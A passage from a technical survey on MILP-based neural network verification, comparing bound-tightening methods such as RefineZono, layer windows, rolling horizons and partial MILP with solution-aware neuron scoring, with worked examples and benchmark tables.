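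This was a favourable case, because only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs remained unstable. The time still fell only by about half, probably because interval arithmetic failed to identify many of the neurons that the LPs later showed to be stable. On a network where interval arithmetic identifies almost no stable neurons, nearly every neuron would need an LP and the method would save very little time.

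Saving time on the bounds can also slow the final MILP by more than the time saved. In the earlier test with reusable bounds over all valid images, the remaining work on the bounds took only 1.49 seconds per image, but the final MILP took 56 seconds instead of 0.08.

For max-pooling, Tjeng and colleagues stop tightening a candidate as soon as the bounds show that it cannot be the maximum.

Tjeng and colleagues released their verifier as the software package MIPVerify. According to the *Core Operations* page of its documentation, the tightening function returns early once a bound passes a cutoff, and it keeps the interval bound as a backup. An early version of MIPVerify used MILPs for tightening by default, with a limit of 20 seconds per solve. The calculation at the start uses the same limit. With solves that can take this long, a network with hundreds of unstable neurons requires some way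 of choosing which ones to tighten with MILPs.

### RefineZono: zonotopes, then MILPs, then LPs

Singh and colleagues designed RefineZono for networks on which progressive tightening is too slow. One of their MNIST networks, written 9×200, has nine hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Interval arithmetic was too loose to be useful on this network, so the method of Tjeng and colleagues would have had to solve LPs neuron by neuron. Solving these LPs took more than 20 minutes per image, before any MILP was solved.

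RefineZono therefore starts from zonotopes. *RAZeR* (2026), a paper on simplifying zonotopes, defines them as convex, centrally symmetric sets that need only a few parameters even in many dimensions. DeepZ describes a zonotope by giving each neuron a linear expression in symbols that range from −1 to 1, and different neurons can share symbols.

In the toy network, the inputs are $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5\eta_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5\eta_2$. The two outputs of the first hidden layer are

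$$x_5 = 1 + 0.5\eta_1 + 0.5\eta_2, \qquad x_6 = 0.25 + 0.25\eta_1 - 0.25\eta_2 + 0.25\eta_3,$$

where $\eta_3$ is a new symbol for the error of the relaxed ReLU. Substituting them into $x_7 = x_5 - x_6 + 1$ gives

$$x_7 = 1.75 + 0.25\eta_1 + 0.75\eta_2 - 0.25\eta_3.$$

The smallest possible value is 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5. The zonotope therefore matches the LP's bound here without a solver, while interval arithmetic gives 0.

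RefineZono then processes the network layer by layer:

1. In the first hidden layer, it uses the zonotope bounds unchanged, since they are exact when the input region is a box.
2. In the next few layers, it computes zonotope bounds and refines them with MILPs under a time limit.
3. In the layers after those, it refines the bounds with LPs instead.
4. In any remaining layers, it uses the zonotope bounds without refinement.
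5. At the output, it checks whether the zonotope contains a point where a rival label's value is at least as large as the correct label's. If there is no such point for any rival, the network is robust.

The user chooses how many layers belong to each stage. MILPs come first because the program for an early neuron contains few binary variables and a better early bound can improve the bounds in every later layer. If step 5 fails, RefineZono can also encode the whole verification problem as one MILP, which makes it a complete verifier. This takes too long on the larger networks.

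The refined bounds enter the zonotope through the parallelogram that replaces each unstable ReLU. For a pre-activation $z$ with bounds $l$ and $u$, the output becomes

$$\lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\eta_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-l\,u}{2(u-l)}.$$

The new symbol's coefficient $\mu$ measures the added error. For $x_8$, DeepZ's bounds of −1.5 and 1 give $\mu = 0.3$, while the MILP's bounds of −1 and 1 give $\mu = 0.25$. If refinement shows that the neuron is stable, RefineZono adds no new symbol, so there is no added error.

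### Ranking the neurons and sharing out the time

Even within one layer, solving a MILP for every neuron can take too long. RefineZono first excludes inactive neurons. All other neurons are candidates for this computation, including those that are always active.

It then ranks the candidates by interval width, $u - l$, widest first. If the following layer is fully connected, it also ranks them by the sum of the absolute values of their outgoing weights, largest first. It adds each neuron's two ranks, and the neurons with the smallest totals get the most solver time.

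In the toy network, DeepZ's intervals for $x_7$ and $x_8$ both have width 2.5. The absolute values of the outgoing weights sum to 3 for $x_7$ (weights 2 and 1) and 2 for $x_8$ (weights 1 and −1). The ranking therefore puts $x_7$ first, although it is already stable. This is reasonable, since tightening $x_7$ by 0.5 improved the bound on $x_{11}$ by 1 in the earlier example.

Ranking neurons by interval width takes almost no time, but width is only a rough guide to how much a solver can tighten the bounds. A wide interval may already be exact, and refining it then achieves nothing. Width also does not depend on where zero lies. The intervals [−0.01, 5] and [−2.5, 2.5] are almost equally wide, but their triangle relaxations have areas of 0.025 and 3.125. The first neuron adds very little relaxation error, and raising its lower bound slightly could make it stable. Choosing which earlier neurons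 keep their binary variables in each program is a separate step, for which Liao and colleagues use scores based on an LP solution.

The time limits depend on the ranking. The highest-ranked fraction $\theta$ of the layer's neurons get a limit of $T$ per solve. A further fraction $\delta$ (not the binary variable from earlier sections) get a limit of $\beta$ times the first group's average solve time. The dual bound is sound whenever the solver stops, so a short limit can make the bounds looser but not invalid.

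Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 60 are candidates, and let $\theta = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.4$, $T = 1$ second and $\beta = 0.5$. The top 20 neurons need 40 solves. If these average 0.4 seconds each, they take 16 seconds in total. The limit for each solve on the other 40 candidates is then 0.2 seconds, so their 80 solves take at most 16 seconds. With a limit of one second per solve for every candidate, the layer could take up to 120 seconds.

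The second limit adapts to the difficulty of the layer, but with $\beta = 0.5$ it is only half the average solve time in the first group. If the two groups are equally difficult, many solves in the second group will time out, even when a little more time would have been enough.

For their fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues used MILPs in layers 2 to 4 and LPs from layer 5 on, with $T = 1$ second and $\beta = 0.5$. They chose $\theta$ so that, within each stage, a smaller share of candidates got the full time limit in deeper layers, and $\delta$ so that every remaining candidate got the shorter limit. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, they raised $T$ to 6 seconds because it has more inputs, which makes each program harder to solve.

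### What RefineZono achieved in 2019

Singh and colleagues evaluated each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network on the first 100 test images, excluding any it misclassified. They tested complete verification on a small MNIST network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons at $\epsilon = 0.03$. They chose this $\epsilon$ so that DeepZ alone could certify fewer than 40% of the images.

Three versions of the verifier used different methods to compute the initial bounds, and called the MILP solver only if those bounds did not prove robustness. All three found the network robust on 85% of the images.

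| Source of the bounds | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 123 s |
| LPs | 35 s |
| Zonotopes (RefineZono) | 28 s |

Interval bounds are quick to compute but leave the solver with a harder problem, while LP bounds take longer to compute. Zonotope bounds gave the lowest total time. RefineZono does not refine hidden neurons with MILPs in this mode, so the result supports using zonotope bounds as the MILP's constants but is not evidence for the ranking or the time limits. The baselines used interval arithmetic and LPs separately, and combining them through progressive tightening might have done better than either.

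In a second test of complete verification, Singh and colleagues used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons but only five inputs, so they could split the input region into 6,300 smaller ones and verify each separately. This took 227 seconds in total, less than a quarter of the time taken by the fastest earlier verifier for these networks.

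They tested the full pipeline on ten other networks, with $\epsilon$ large enough to make complete verification infeasible. The next table gives the percentage of images each method certified and the average time per image.

| Network | Trained to be robust | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | DeepPoly time | RefineZono time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | Yes | 0.07 | 38 | 53 | 53 | 0.3 s | 381 s |
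| MNIST 6×100 | No | 0.02 | 31 | 47 | 67 | 0.2 s | 194 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | No | 0.02 | 28 | 44 | 59 | 0.3 s | 246 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | No | 0.015 | 13 | 32 | 39 | 0.5 s | 567 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | No | 0.015 | 12 | 30 | 38 | 0.9 s | 826 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | No | 0.12 | 7 | 13 | 21 | 6 s | 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | Yes | 0.2 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 61 s | 193 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | Yes | 0.1 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 400 s | 665 s |
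| CIFAR-10 6×100 | No | 0.0012 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 0.6 s | 765 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Yes | 0.03 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 20 s | 550 s |

RefineZono certified more images than DeepPoly on six networks and the same number on the other four. Its largest gain was on the 6×100 MNIST network, from 47% to 67%, but it took about a thousand times as long as DeepPoly. On the 9×200 network the gain was 8 percentage points, or about eight images.

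The comparison with DeepZ is a better measure of the refinement itself, because RefineZono starts from DeepZ's relaxation. On the CIFAR-10 6×100 network, refinement raised the share from 31% to 46%, but DeepPoly reached the same 46% in 0.6 seconds. RefineZono spent much of its solver time there making up for a weaker starting point. Singh and colleagues expected better results from refining DeepPoly's bounds instead. ERAN, the public toolbox that contains RefineZono, later added RefinePoly, which does this.

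They also tuned the settings for each network, so a first attempt on a new network may do worse. These results are from 2019, and GPU-based verifiers have since changed the comparison. α,β-CROWN won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It relies mainly on bound propagation and branch and bound on GPUs, and adds a MILP for smaller networks.

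Singh and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing it on the 9×200 network, so that the lowest-ranked neurons got the most solver time. The average time hardly changed, and the verifier failed on two images that it had certified with the original ranking. This is weak evidence that the ranking helps, because the difference is small and they tested only one network. Every candidate still got some solver time in the reversed run, so the test measured only the effect of giving the longer time limits to low-ranked neurons. Skipping those neurons altogether might have a larger effect.

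### Why some networks were cheaper to refine

The number of neurons was a poor predictor of RefineZono's running time. ConvBig has 34,688 neurons and took 193 seconds per image, while ConvSmall for MNIST has 3,604 and took 748 seconds, even with a smaller $\epsilon$ and the same solver settings. Singh and colleagues attribute this to ConvBig's robust training, which leaves fewer candidates and makes each easier for the solver. The three slowest networks all had ordinary training. However, the robustly trained 5×100 network, tested at a larger $\epsilon$, took about twice as long as the ordinarily trained 6×100 network.

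Tjeng and colleagues believe that robust networks have more stable ReLUs in the box around an image because they must give nearly the same output throughout it. They compared four versions of one architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, each trained to be robust at a different value of $\epsilon$. The table gives each version's results at the value used in its training.

| $\epsilon$ | Unstable | Always active | Always inactive | Ordinary test error |
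|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1,553 | 3,130 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 3,203 | 1,486 | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 151 | 3,991 | 662 | 11.4% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 4,353 | 279 | 26.1% |

The box became four times as wide in every dimension, but the number of unstable neurons rose by less than half. The trade-off was lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

Most of the stable neurons were inactive at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but active at $\epsilon = 0.4$. RefineZono counts active neurons as candidates, so the last network would have about 4,500 candidates but only 173 unstable neurons. Each program would contain few binary variables and should be quick to solve, but there would be thousands of them. On a network like this, it would make sense to exclude active neurons unless their bounds are clearly preventing the proof from succeeding.

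The number of candidates is also why Singh and colleagues left convolutional layers unrefined. With 1,000 candidates, two solves per candidate and a limit of 10 seconds per solve, one layer could take up to 5.6 hours if the solves run one after another. They refined only the fully connected layers of these networks, which have fewer candidates, and used longer time limits there (10 seconds per MILP, or 15 seconds per LP on ConvSuper). This raised the certified share on MNIST ConvSmall from DeepZ's 7% to 21%, but the bounds entering the fully connected layers still contain the slack from every convolutional layer.

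### A procedure for choosing the method

A practitioner can combine these methods as follows to answer a single robustness question. The thresholds are starting points and will need some tuning for a new network.

1. **Try to answer the question before refining anything.** Run a gradient-based attack, and stop if it finds an adversarial example. Otherwise bound the margin over each rival label, first with a fast propagation method and then with one LP per rival. Stop if every lower bound is positive. In the toy network, the zonotope's lower bound on the margin is −0.45, which proves nothing, but one LP raises it to 0.75, and no hidden neuron needs refinement.

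2. **Bound the first hidden layer.** Use interval arithmetic if the input region is a box, and LPs if other linear inequalities define it.

3. **Begin each later layer with cheap bounds.** Recompute them from the refined bounds of the layers before, and intersect the results of all the methods used. Exclude inactive neurons. Keep active ones only if later layers will use LPs or propagation and there is time to spare.

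4. **Find out how much a solver could gain.** Run the network on a few hundred inputs from the region, including those from the attack, and record the smallest and largest value of each remaining neuron. No solver can move a bound past a recorded value, so if the two are close, skip that solve. In the toy network, the input (1, 1) attains the upper bounds of $x_7$ and $x_8$, which leaves only the two minimisations.

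5. **Solve LPs for the bounds that could still improve.** Stop work on a neuron as soon as an LP shows that it is inactive. Run the network on the input from each LP solution as well, since this may show that the new bound is already exact.

6. **In layers 2 to 4, solve MILPs for the most promising neurons.** Rank them by the possible gain from step 4, updated after the LPs, and by their outgoing weights. Start with a limit of about one second per solve and always read the dual bound. Use the times of the first group to set the limit for the next.

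7. **Switch to a cheaper method when the current one stops helping.** If most MILPs in a layer time out with bounds hardly better than the LP's, use only LPs from the next layer on. If the LPs hardly improve on propagation, stop using them too. A convolutional layer with thousands of candidates may justify propagation alone from the start.

8. **Test the margins again after each refined layer.** Propagate the new bounds to the output and stop once the margin over every rival is positive. If some margins are still undecided after the last layer, use all the bounds as constants in a final MILP and give it the remaining time. If that also times out, the answer is "unknown".

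Longer time limits make sense when the bounds will serve as constants in many later optimisations over the same input region, as in the work of Fischetti and Jo. If an extra hour of tightening saves one second per later solve, the hour is recovered after 3,600 solves, so it is worthwhile for a model in daily use but not for a single image.

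## Making each program smaller

The program for a hidden neuron grows with depth. In a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, the program for a neuron in layer 8 can have up to 700 binary variables. Bounds also tend to loosen with depth, which makes more neurons unstable and the big-M constants larger. Liao and colleagues ran the full MILP on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. For one image, the first two layers had 116 unstable neurons, and bounding the third layer with a binary variable for each of them took 3,300 seconds.

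A solver stopped at a time limit may return a bound hardly better than the LP's. One alternative is to encode only a window of layers just before the neuron and represent the earlier layers by bounds already computed. Another is partial MILP, which encodes all earlier layers but keeps binary variables for only a few unstable neurons.

### Why the bounds stay sound

The feasible points of the full MILP are exactly the network's runs on inputs in the region. A window drops the constraints of the earliest layers and requires only that the outputs of its first layer stay within their known bounds, which every run satisfies if the bounds are sound. Partial MILP lets some binary variables take fractional values, which also keeps every run feasible. Both methods therefore only add points to the feasible set.

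The smaller program's feasible set contains the full program's, so its minimum cannot be higher and its maximum cannot be lower. Its optimum is therefore a sound bound, though it may be loose. If the solver stops early, the dual bound is also sound but may be loose.

In the full MILP, the incumbent is a value that the neuron takes on some input, but in a smaller program it may come from one of the added points. A negative incumbent in a minimisation therefore no longer proves that the neuron can be inactive. It shows only that solving this program cannot prove the neuron always active, which is still a good reason to stop if only the sign matters.

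### Encoding only a window of layers

For a neuron in layer $t$, a window of length $H$ starts at the outputs of layer $s = t - H$, or at the input if $H \geq t$. When $s \geq 1$, the lower bound comes from

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min \;\; & z_j^{(t)} \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & \max(0, l^{(s)}) \leq a^{(s)} \leq \max(0, u^{(s)}), \\
& z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} a^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \quad i = s+1, \dots, t, \\
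& \text{the ReLU encoding and known bounds of layers } s+1, \dots, t-1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The program has binary variables for at most $H - 1$ layers, no matter how deep the neuron is. With $H = 1$, it has no binary variables and reduces to interval arithmetic.

The toy network shows how a short window can loosen a bound. Suppose we want the maximum of $x_{12} = x_9 - x_{10} + 1$ and already have the exact bounds [1, 3] for $x_7$ and [−1, 1] for $x_8$. A window of length 1 ignores how $x_9$ and $x_{10}$ vary together, so it gives an upper bound of 4, the same as interval arithmetic. A window of length 2 starts at $x_5$ and $x_6$, so it includes the definitions of $x_7$ and $x_8$. These definitions imply $x_8 = x_7 - 2$, and with this relation the program gives the exact maximum, 3.

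The longer window still allows pairs of values at its starting edge that the network cannot produce, such as $x_5 = 0$ with $x_6 = 1$. These pairs don't loosen the bound on $x_{12}$, but they might loosen bounds in a deeper network. More solver time cannot remove this slack, because the program omits the constraints that link those outputs to the network's input. A short window can even give a looser bound than an LP over the whole network. For the lower bound of $x_7$, a window of length 1 gives 0 and the LP gives 0.5, so intersecting new bounds with old ones matters here too.

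### Divide and Slide

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) combines windows with a gradual refinement of the activation functions. Its tool, LayR, also handles sigmoid and tanh, using piecewise enclosures like those in the section on encoding. One segment per activation function gives an LP relaxation, and more segments require binary variables. Two segments that meet at zero reproduce a ReLU exactly.

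LayR works as follows:

1. Compute an initial interval for every neuron by intersecting the results of interval arithmetic and ERAN. Give every activation function one segment.
2. In the current layer, rank the neurons by interval width divided by number of segments. In fully connected layers, also multiply by the neuron's weight into the next layer.
3. Give each neuron in a chosen top percentage one more segment, and recompute its interval with a MILP that covers only the window.
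4. Move to the next layer. After the last one, repeat the whole pass a set number of times.

Huang and colleagues tested seven networks on four images each, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. They measured how much LayR narrowed the interval for the correct label's final value, compared with ERAN. On a sigmoid network with 500 neurons in five layers, two passes with a window of length 3 narrowed the interval by 26% to 55% in 15 to 17 minutes. On an MNIST convolutional network with 21,262 neurons, four passes narrowed it by 57% to 80%, but took four to just over five hours per image.

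On their largest network, which has 87,394 neurons, they shortened the window to 2 to keep the programs manageable, and the interval narrowed by only 2% to 4%. They attribute this small gain to the short window. Solving only LPs inside the same windows worked well on the shallowest convolutional network, but on the deeper ones the MILPs gave clearly narrower intervals.

Huang and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the exact values as the number of segments grows, if the window reaches back to the input. This guarantee does not hold for shorter windows. They consider running time the method's main weakness, because refining one neuron can still require solving a MILP with hundreds of integer variables. They suggest that choosing neurons better would reduce that number.

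### Rolling horizons

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) uses windows and gives every unstable ReLU inside the window a binary variable, without gradual refinement. The first window ends at layer 2, and each later window ends one layer further on. In a network with four hidden layers and $H = 2$, the start and end layers are (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4), where 0 is the input. With $H = 3$, they are (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 4).

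For each neuron in the end layer, the method minimises and maximises the pre-activation and stops once the dual bound proves the neuron stable. Each solve has a 30-second limit. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads to bound all 256 neurons of a layer at once, so a layer took at most about a minute.

They compared the bounds with those from other methods on 85 verification problems from a competition benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks. CROWN in the table is a bound propagation method that gives the same bounds as DeepPoly, and α-CROWN tightens these bounds with gradient steps. The full MILP had the same 30-second limit as the windows.

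| Method | Unstable neurons (average) | Interval width (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96.2 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 53.5 |
| Full MILP, 30 s per solve | 102.1 | 12.9 |
| Windows, 30 s per solve | 101.8 | 12.4 |

The full MILP's bounds were slightly wider on average than those from the windows. This must be because some solves did not finish within the time limit, since without a limit the full MILP's bounds could not be looser. Using windows also reduced the average time to compute the bounds from 121 to 90 seconds.

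However, these windows were long relative to the networks, with lengths of 2, 3 and 5 for two, four and six hidden layers. By the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for the sequence, only the program for the last hidden layer was smaller than the full MILP in the larger networks, and none was smaller in the smallest networks. The close agreement in the table therefore does not show that short windows work well.

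In a test of shorter windows on one difficult problem, the method proved no neuron stable in the third and fourth hidden layers with $H = 2$, but with $H = 3$ it found almost as many stable neurons as the full MILP. Keeping the second-to-last layer of ReLUs in the program therefore preserved most of the stable neurons, even without the layers before it. Removing the 30-second limit hardly changed the number of stable neurons on this problem, although the solves for the deeper layers then took more than four hours.

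The windows' neuron bounds were similar in average width to the full MILP's, but they gave a much looser bound at the output. Zhao and colleagues used each set of bounds in the LP relaxation of the final verification problem. The average lower bound was −0.64 with the full MILP's bounds and −24.77 with those from the windows, compared with −578 for α-CROWN. A few problems with very loose bounds could account for most of the difference between the windows and the full MILP.

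### Partial MILP

One can also keep the layers before a window in the program and relax their ReLUs to triangles, instead of dropping those layers. This keeps the window linked to the input but adds continuous variables and constraints. Partial MILP generalises this idea by allowing the neurons with binary variables to be anywhere in the earlier layers.

An unstable neuron that keeps its binary variable is open. With no open neurons, the program is the LP relaxation, and with all unstable neurons open it is the full MILP. Liao and colleagues compute the bounds as follows:

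1. Bound the first layer with interval arithmetic.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, choose the $K$ earlier unstable neurons that matter most for that target.
3. Minimise and maximise the target's pre-activation with those $K$ neurons open and the rest relaxed. Include all bounds from earlier layers as constraints.
4. When the layer is complete, use its bounds for the next one.

Each target has its own set of open neurons.

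Once the solver fixes all $K$ binary variables, an LP remains. There are $2^K$ ways to fix them, so Liao and colleagues bound the computation for one solve by that for $2^K$ LPs. This is about 2.1 million LPs for $K = 21$ and about $8 \times 10^{34}$ for $K = 116$. Pruning usually means the solver needs far fewer. The total computation grows exponentially with $K$, but the number of solves is only proportional to the number of neurons.

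### Weight times width, and scores from branching rules

A poor choice of open neurons makes the bound looser but never unsound, so any heuristic is safe. The simplest score for an earlier neuron is the absolute value of its weight into the target multiplied by the width of its interval:

$$|w|\,(u - l).$$

Liao and colleagues take this rule from Huang and colleagues, and it resembles the ranking in RefineZono. Their version considers only the layer just before the target, whereas LayR can have binary variables in several layers of its window.

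The rule ignores the sign of the weight. If the solver maximises the target and the weight is negative, the LP already gives the neuron its true output, so opening the neuron gains nothing, however wide its interval is.

Rules for choosing where to split in branch and bound take the sign into account. Liao and colleagues adapt two of them, BaB-SR from Bunel and colleagues and a later variant called FSB. Both estimate how strongly each earlier neuron affects the target. They start from the target's weights and work backwards, multiplying by the weights of each layer and, at each unstable ReLU, by the slope $u/(u-l)$ of the triangle's upper edge. Let $\lambda$ be the resulting estimate, positive if raising the neuron's output would raise the target during a maximisation. Leaving out the terms for biases, the score is

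$$\max(\lambda, 0) \cdot \frac{-l\,u}{u - l}.$$

The fraction is the height of the triangle at $z = 0$, which is the largest error the relaxation can introduce. The score therefore multiplies the largest possible error by its estimated effect. Liao and colleagues call such scores global because they do not depend on where the LP's optimum lies.

The score can be inaccurate. At the LP's optimum, the pre-activation may be far from zero and the actual error may be small. The slope may also be wrong. If the LP pushes a later neuron's output down, that neuron passes on a small change in full when it is active and not at all when it is inactive. The score uses a fixed fraction in both cases, so it can be too high or too low.

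### Solution-aware scoring

Liao and colleagues avoid this guesswork by first solving one LP for the target with no neurons open. Suppose the LP maximises the target $z$. Let $b$ be a neuron in the layer just before it, with weight $w_b$ into $z$. In the LP solution, $b$ has pre-activation $v_b$ and output $o_b$. The true output for this pre-activation would be $\max(0, v_b)$. Correcting the output would lower the target by

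$$S(b) = w_b \,\bigl(o_b - \max(0, v_b)\bigr),$$

and this is the solution-aware score. If $w_b$ is negative, the output is already correct and the score is zero. If $w_b$ is positive, the LP pushes the output to the triangle's upper edge, so the score is the weight times the height of the triangle above the ReLU at $v_b$.

The score never underestimates the gain from opening $b$ alone. To see why, take the LP solution, replace $o_b$ with $\max(0, v_b)$ and adjust $z$ accordingly. The output of $b$ feeds only into the target, so all other values can stay as they were. The changed point satisfies every constraint of the program with $b$ open, and its target value is the LP's maximum minus $S(b)$. The maximum of that program is at least as high. Opening $b$ can therefore lower the bound by at most $S(b)$:

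$$0 \;\leq\; \text{gain from opening } b \;\leq\; S(b).$$

The gain cannot be negative because opening a neuron only removes feasible points. It can be smaller than $S(b)$ because the solver may find a better point elsewhere once $b$ is open. If $S(b)$ is zero, opening $b$ alone gives no gain.

For a neuron two layers before the target, Liao and colleagues follow the correction through the layer in between. If the LP pushes a middle neuron's output up, that neuron passes on the change multiplied by $u/(u-l)$. If the LP pushes the output down, the neuron passes on only the part of the change that happens while its pre-activation is positive. They prove that this score is never too low either. The proof holds only if the corrected pre-activations stay within the middle layer's bounds, and very tight bounds from another method could prevent that. This would affect only which neurons are chosen,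 not whether the result is sound.

The small network from Marzari and colleagues outputs $2p + q - 2r$, where $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(4p - 2q)$, and the aim is to find the minimum output. The LP gives a minimum of −40.69, at $p = 6.125$ and $q = 0$. The pre-activation of $r$ is 24.5 there, so the exact ReLU would also output 24.5, but the relaxation allows 26.47. The gap is 1.97, and $r$ has a weight of −2 in the network's output, so its score is 2 × 1.97 = 3.94.

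The true output of $p$ is 5.5, which is 0.625 lower. Correcting it lowers $2p$ by 1.25, which lowers the final value by the same amount. It also lowers the pre-activation of $r$ by 2.5. Since the slope is 28/64, the output of $r$ falls by 1.09, which raises the final value by 2.19. The final value therefore rises by 2.19 − 1.25 = 0.94.

| Neuron | Global score | Solution-aware score | Actual gain from opening it alone |
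|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 31.5 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| $p$ | 4.38 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| $q$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of score rank the neurons correctly here, but the global scores are several times too high. The rule based on weight and width is limited to the layer before the target, so it can open only $r$, and its bound stays at −36.75.

Opening both $r$ and $p$ gives the exact minimum, −33. The combined gain is 7.69, well above the sum of the two scores, 4.88. Once $r$ is open, it passes on the whole correction of 2.5 instead of 1.09, so opening $p$ improves the bound much more. A ranking from a single LP solution cannot show such interactions between layers.

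### How the width falls with the number of open neurons

Liao and colleagues varied $K$ for the third layer of the 5×100 network, using solution-aware scores to choose among the 116 unstable neurons. The table gives the average interval width in that layer for one image.

| Open neurons | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LP) | 1.76 | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 1.53 | 16 s |
| 10 | 1.37 | 23 s |
| 15 | 1.25 | 25 s |
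| 21 | 1.13 | 48 s |
| 25 | 1.06 | 140 s |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373 s |
| 116 (full MILP) | 0.90 | 3,300 s |

With 21 open neurons, partial MILP achieved 73% of the full MILP's improvement over the LP in 1.4% of the full MILP's time. The time grew slowly up to about 20 neurons because Gurobi could avoid most of the $2^K$ combinations. From 21 to 29 neurons, the time rose almost eightfold, while the width fell by only 0.12 more.

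It is fairer to compare partial MILP with a full MILP that has a time limit, since the full MILP doesn't have to run to completion. Liao and colleagues made this comparison on layer 7 of a deeper network. Both methods used the bounds that partial MILP had computed for the earlier layers.

| Partial MILP: open neurons | Time | Average width | Full MILP: time | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
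| 1 | 14 s | 3.23 | 28 s | 3.25 |
| 5 | 19 s | 2.86 | 206 s | 2.85 |
| 6 | 21 s | 2.80 | 407 s | 2.80 |
| 7 | 24 s | 2.75 | 606 s | 2.74 |

The full MILP needed twice as long to match the bound obtained with one open neuron and about 25 times as long to match the bound with seven, so the smaller program's advantage grew with the accuracy required. The full MILP would give the tighter bound if it could finish, but within the time limit it has to divide its search among many binary variables, most of which hardly affect the target. These comparisons cover single images and single layers, so the exact factors may not carry over to other networks.

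### Which score works best

Liao and colleagues compared the scores on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, measuring the average bound width in its fourth layer for one image. Opening 10 neurons chosen by solution-aware scores matched opening 22 chosen by global scores, and opening 4 matched opening 24 chosen by weight and width. All three rules did better than random choice. On a second image, global scores needed about three times as many open neurons as solution-aware scores.

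The difference in running time between global and solution-aware scores was smaller than one would expect from these counts. Many of the neurons that global scores select are irrelevant to the target, and the solver can deal with them quickly. But their number varies from one target to the next, so running times varied about twice as much across the output neurons with global scores as with solution-aware scores. This makes it harder to choose a suitable $K$ in advance.

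Solution-aware scores were a poor guide to the order in which the solver should split on open neurons. With 45 open neurons, Gurobi took 252 seconds using its own order and 448 seconds to reach the same bound using the order given by the scores. A fixed order from the global scores took 251 seconds. Liao and colleagues explain that a solution-aware score is accurate only near the LP solution it came from, and each split moves the optimum. It therefore makes sense to use these scores to select the open neurons and let the solver choose the order.

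### How many neurons to open in each layer

Bounding the hidden layers with LPs and opening many neurons only for the final output could save time, but it can make the bounds on later layers much looser. Liao and colleagues tested this by bounding the third layer of the 5×100 network twice, once with LP bounds for the second layer and once with partial MILP bounds. For the same number of open neurons, the third layer's intervals were much narrower with the partial MILP bounds.

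In the MNIST networks, Liao and colleagues open at least 48 neurons for each target in layer 2, then 21, 11, 6, 3, 2 and 1 in the following layers, and 14 for the output. The LPs become larger with depth, so they chose these numbers to make each hidden layer take about the same time. They open up to three more neurons for a target if those neurons' scores exceed 0.01. On one image, a solve for the 5×100 network took 0.41 seconds on average and 1.87 seconds at most.

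The convolutional network needed different settings, with 200 open neurons in the second layer, none in the third and between 45 and 300 for the output. Almost all its solves were short, averaging one second on a hard image, but one with about 200 open neurons took 609 seconds, so a time limit can still be useful in partial MILP. Liao and colleagues use these settings in Hybrid MILP, a verifier that runs partial MILP only on images that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided.

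### Removing binary variables at no cost

Partial MILP normally loses some accuracy for each neuron it relaxes, but the sign argument above identifies neurons it can relax without losing any. When the solver maximises the target, a neuron in the preceding layer with a negative weight to the target never needs a binary variable, because lowering its output to the correct value in any solution can only raise the target. When the solver minimises the target, the same holds for neurons with positive weights.

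Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of binary variables by writing the ReLU as $(z + |z|)/2$. When the program minimises a sum, an absolute value with a positive coefficient needs only linear constraints, while one with a negative coefficient needs a binary variable. If the signs of the weights are balanced, this removes half of the binary variables in the last hidden layer without changing the optimum. They also prove that no such reduction is possible for earlier layers, assuming P ≠ NP.

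Their verifier, LayerABS, treats each hidden layer in turn as the last one, so the reduction applies every time it bounds a hidden neuron. For layer 2, all binary variables are in the layer just before the target, and the encoding removes about half of them. For layer 8 of a network with equally wide layers, it removes variables from only one of the seven preceding layers. Xu and colleagues report that the encoding alone reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP. In a partial MILP, solution-aware scoring already leaves out the same binary variables because it gives their neurons a score of zero.

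## What tighter bounds gain and what they cost

Tighter bounds are worth computing if they make later work faster by more than the time they take, or if they settle a question that would otherwise stay open. Suppose the bounds take $T$ seconds to compute, and each later solve over the network then takes $s_1$ seconds instead of $s_0$. After $n$ solves, the tightening has saved time overall if

$$T < n\,(s_0 - s_1).$$

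The bounds can be reused for all $n$ solves only if they are valid for each solve's input region. When a model is used repeatedly over one region, $n$ can be large, but in robustness verification each image has its own input box, so $n$ is close to 1. Verification also has stronger alternatives to MILP, because verifiers that run on GPUs can often determine whether a network is robust without one.

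### LP and MILP bounds on MNIST networks

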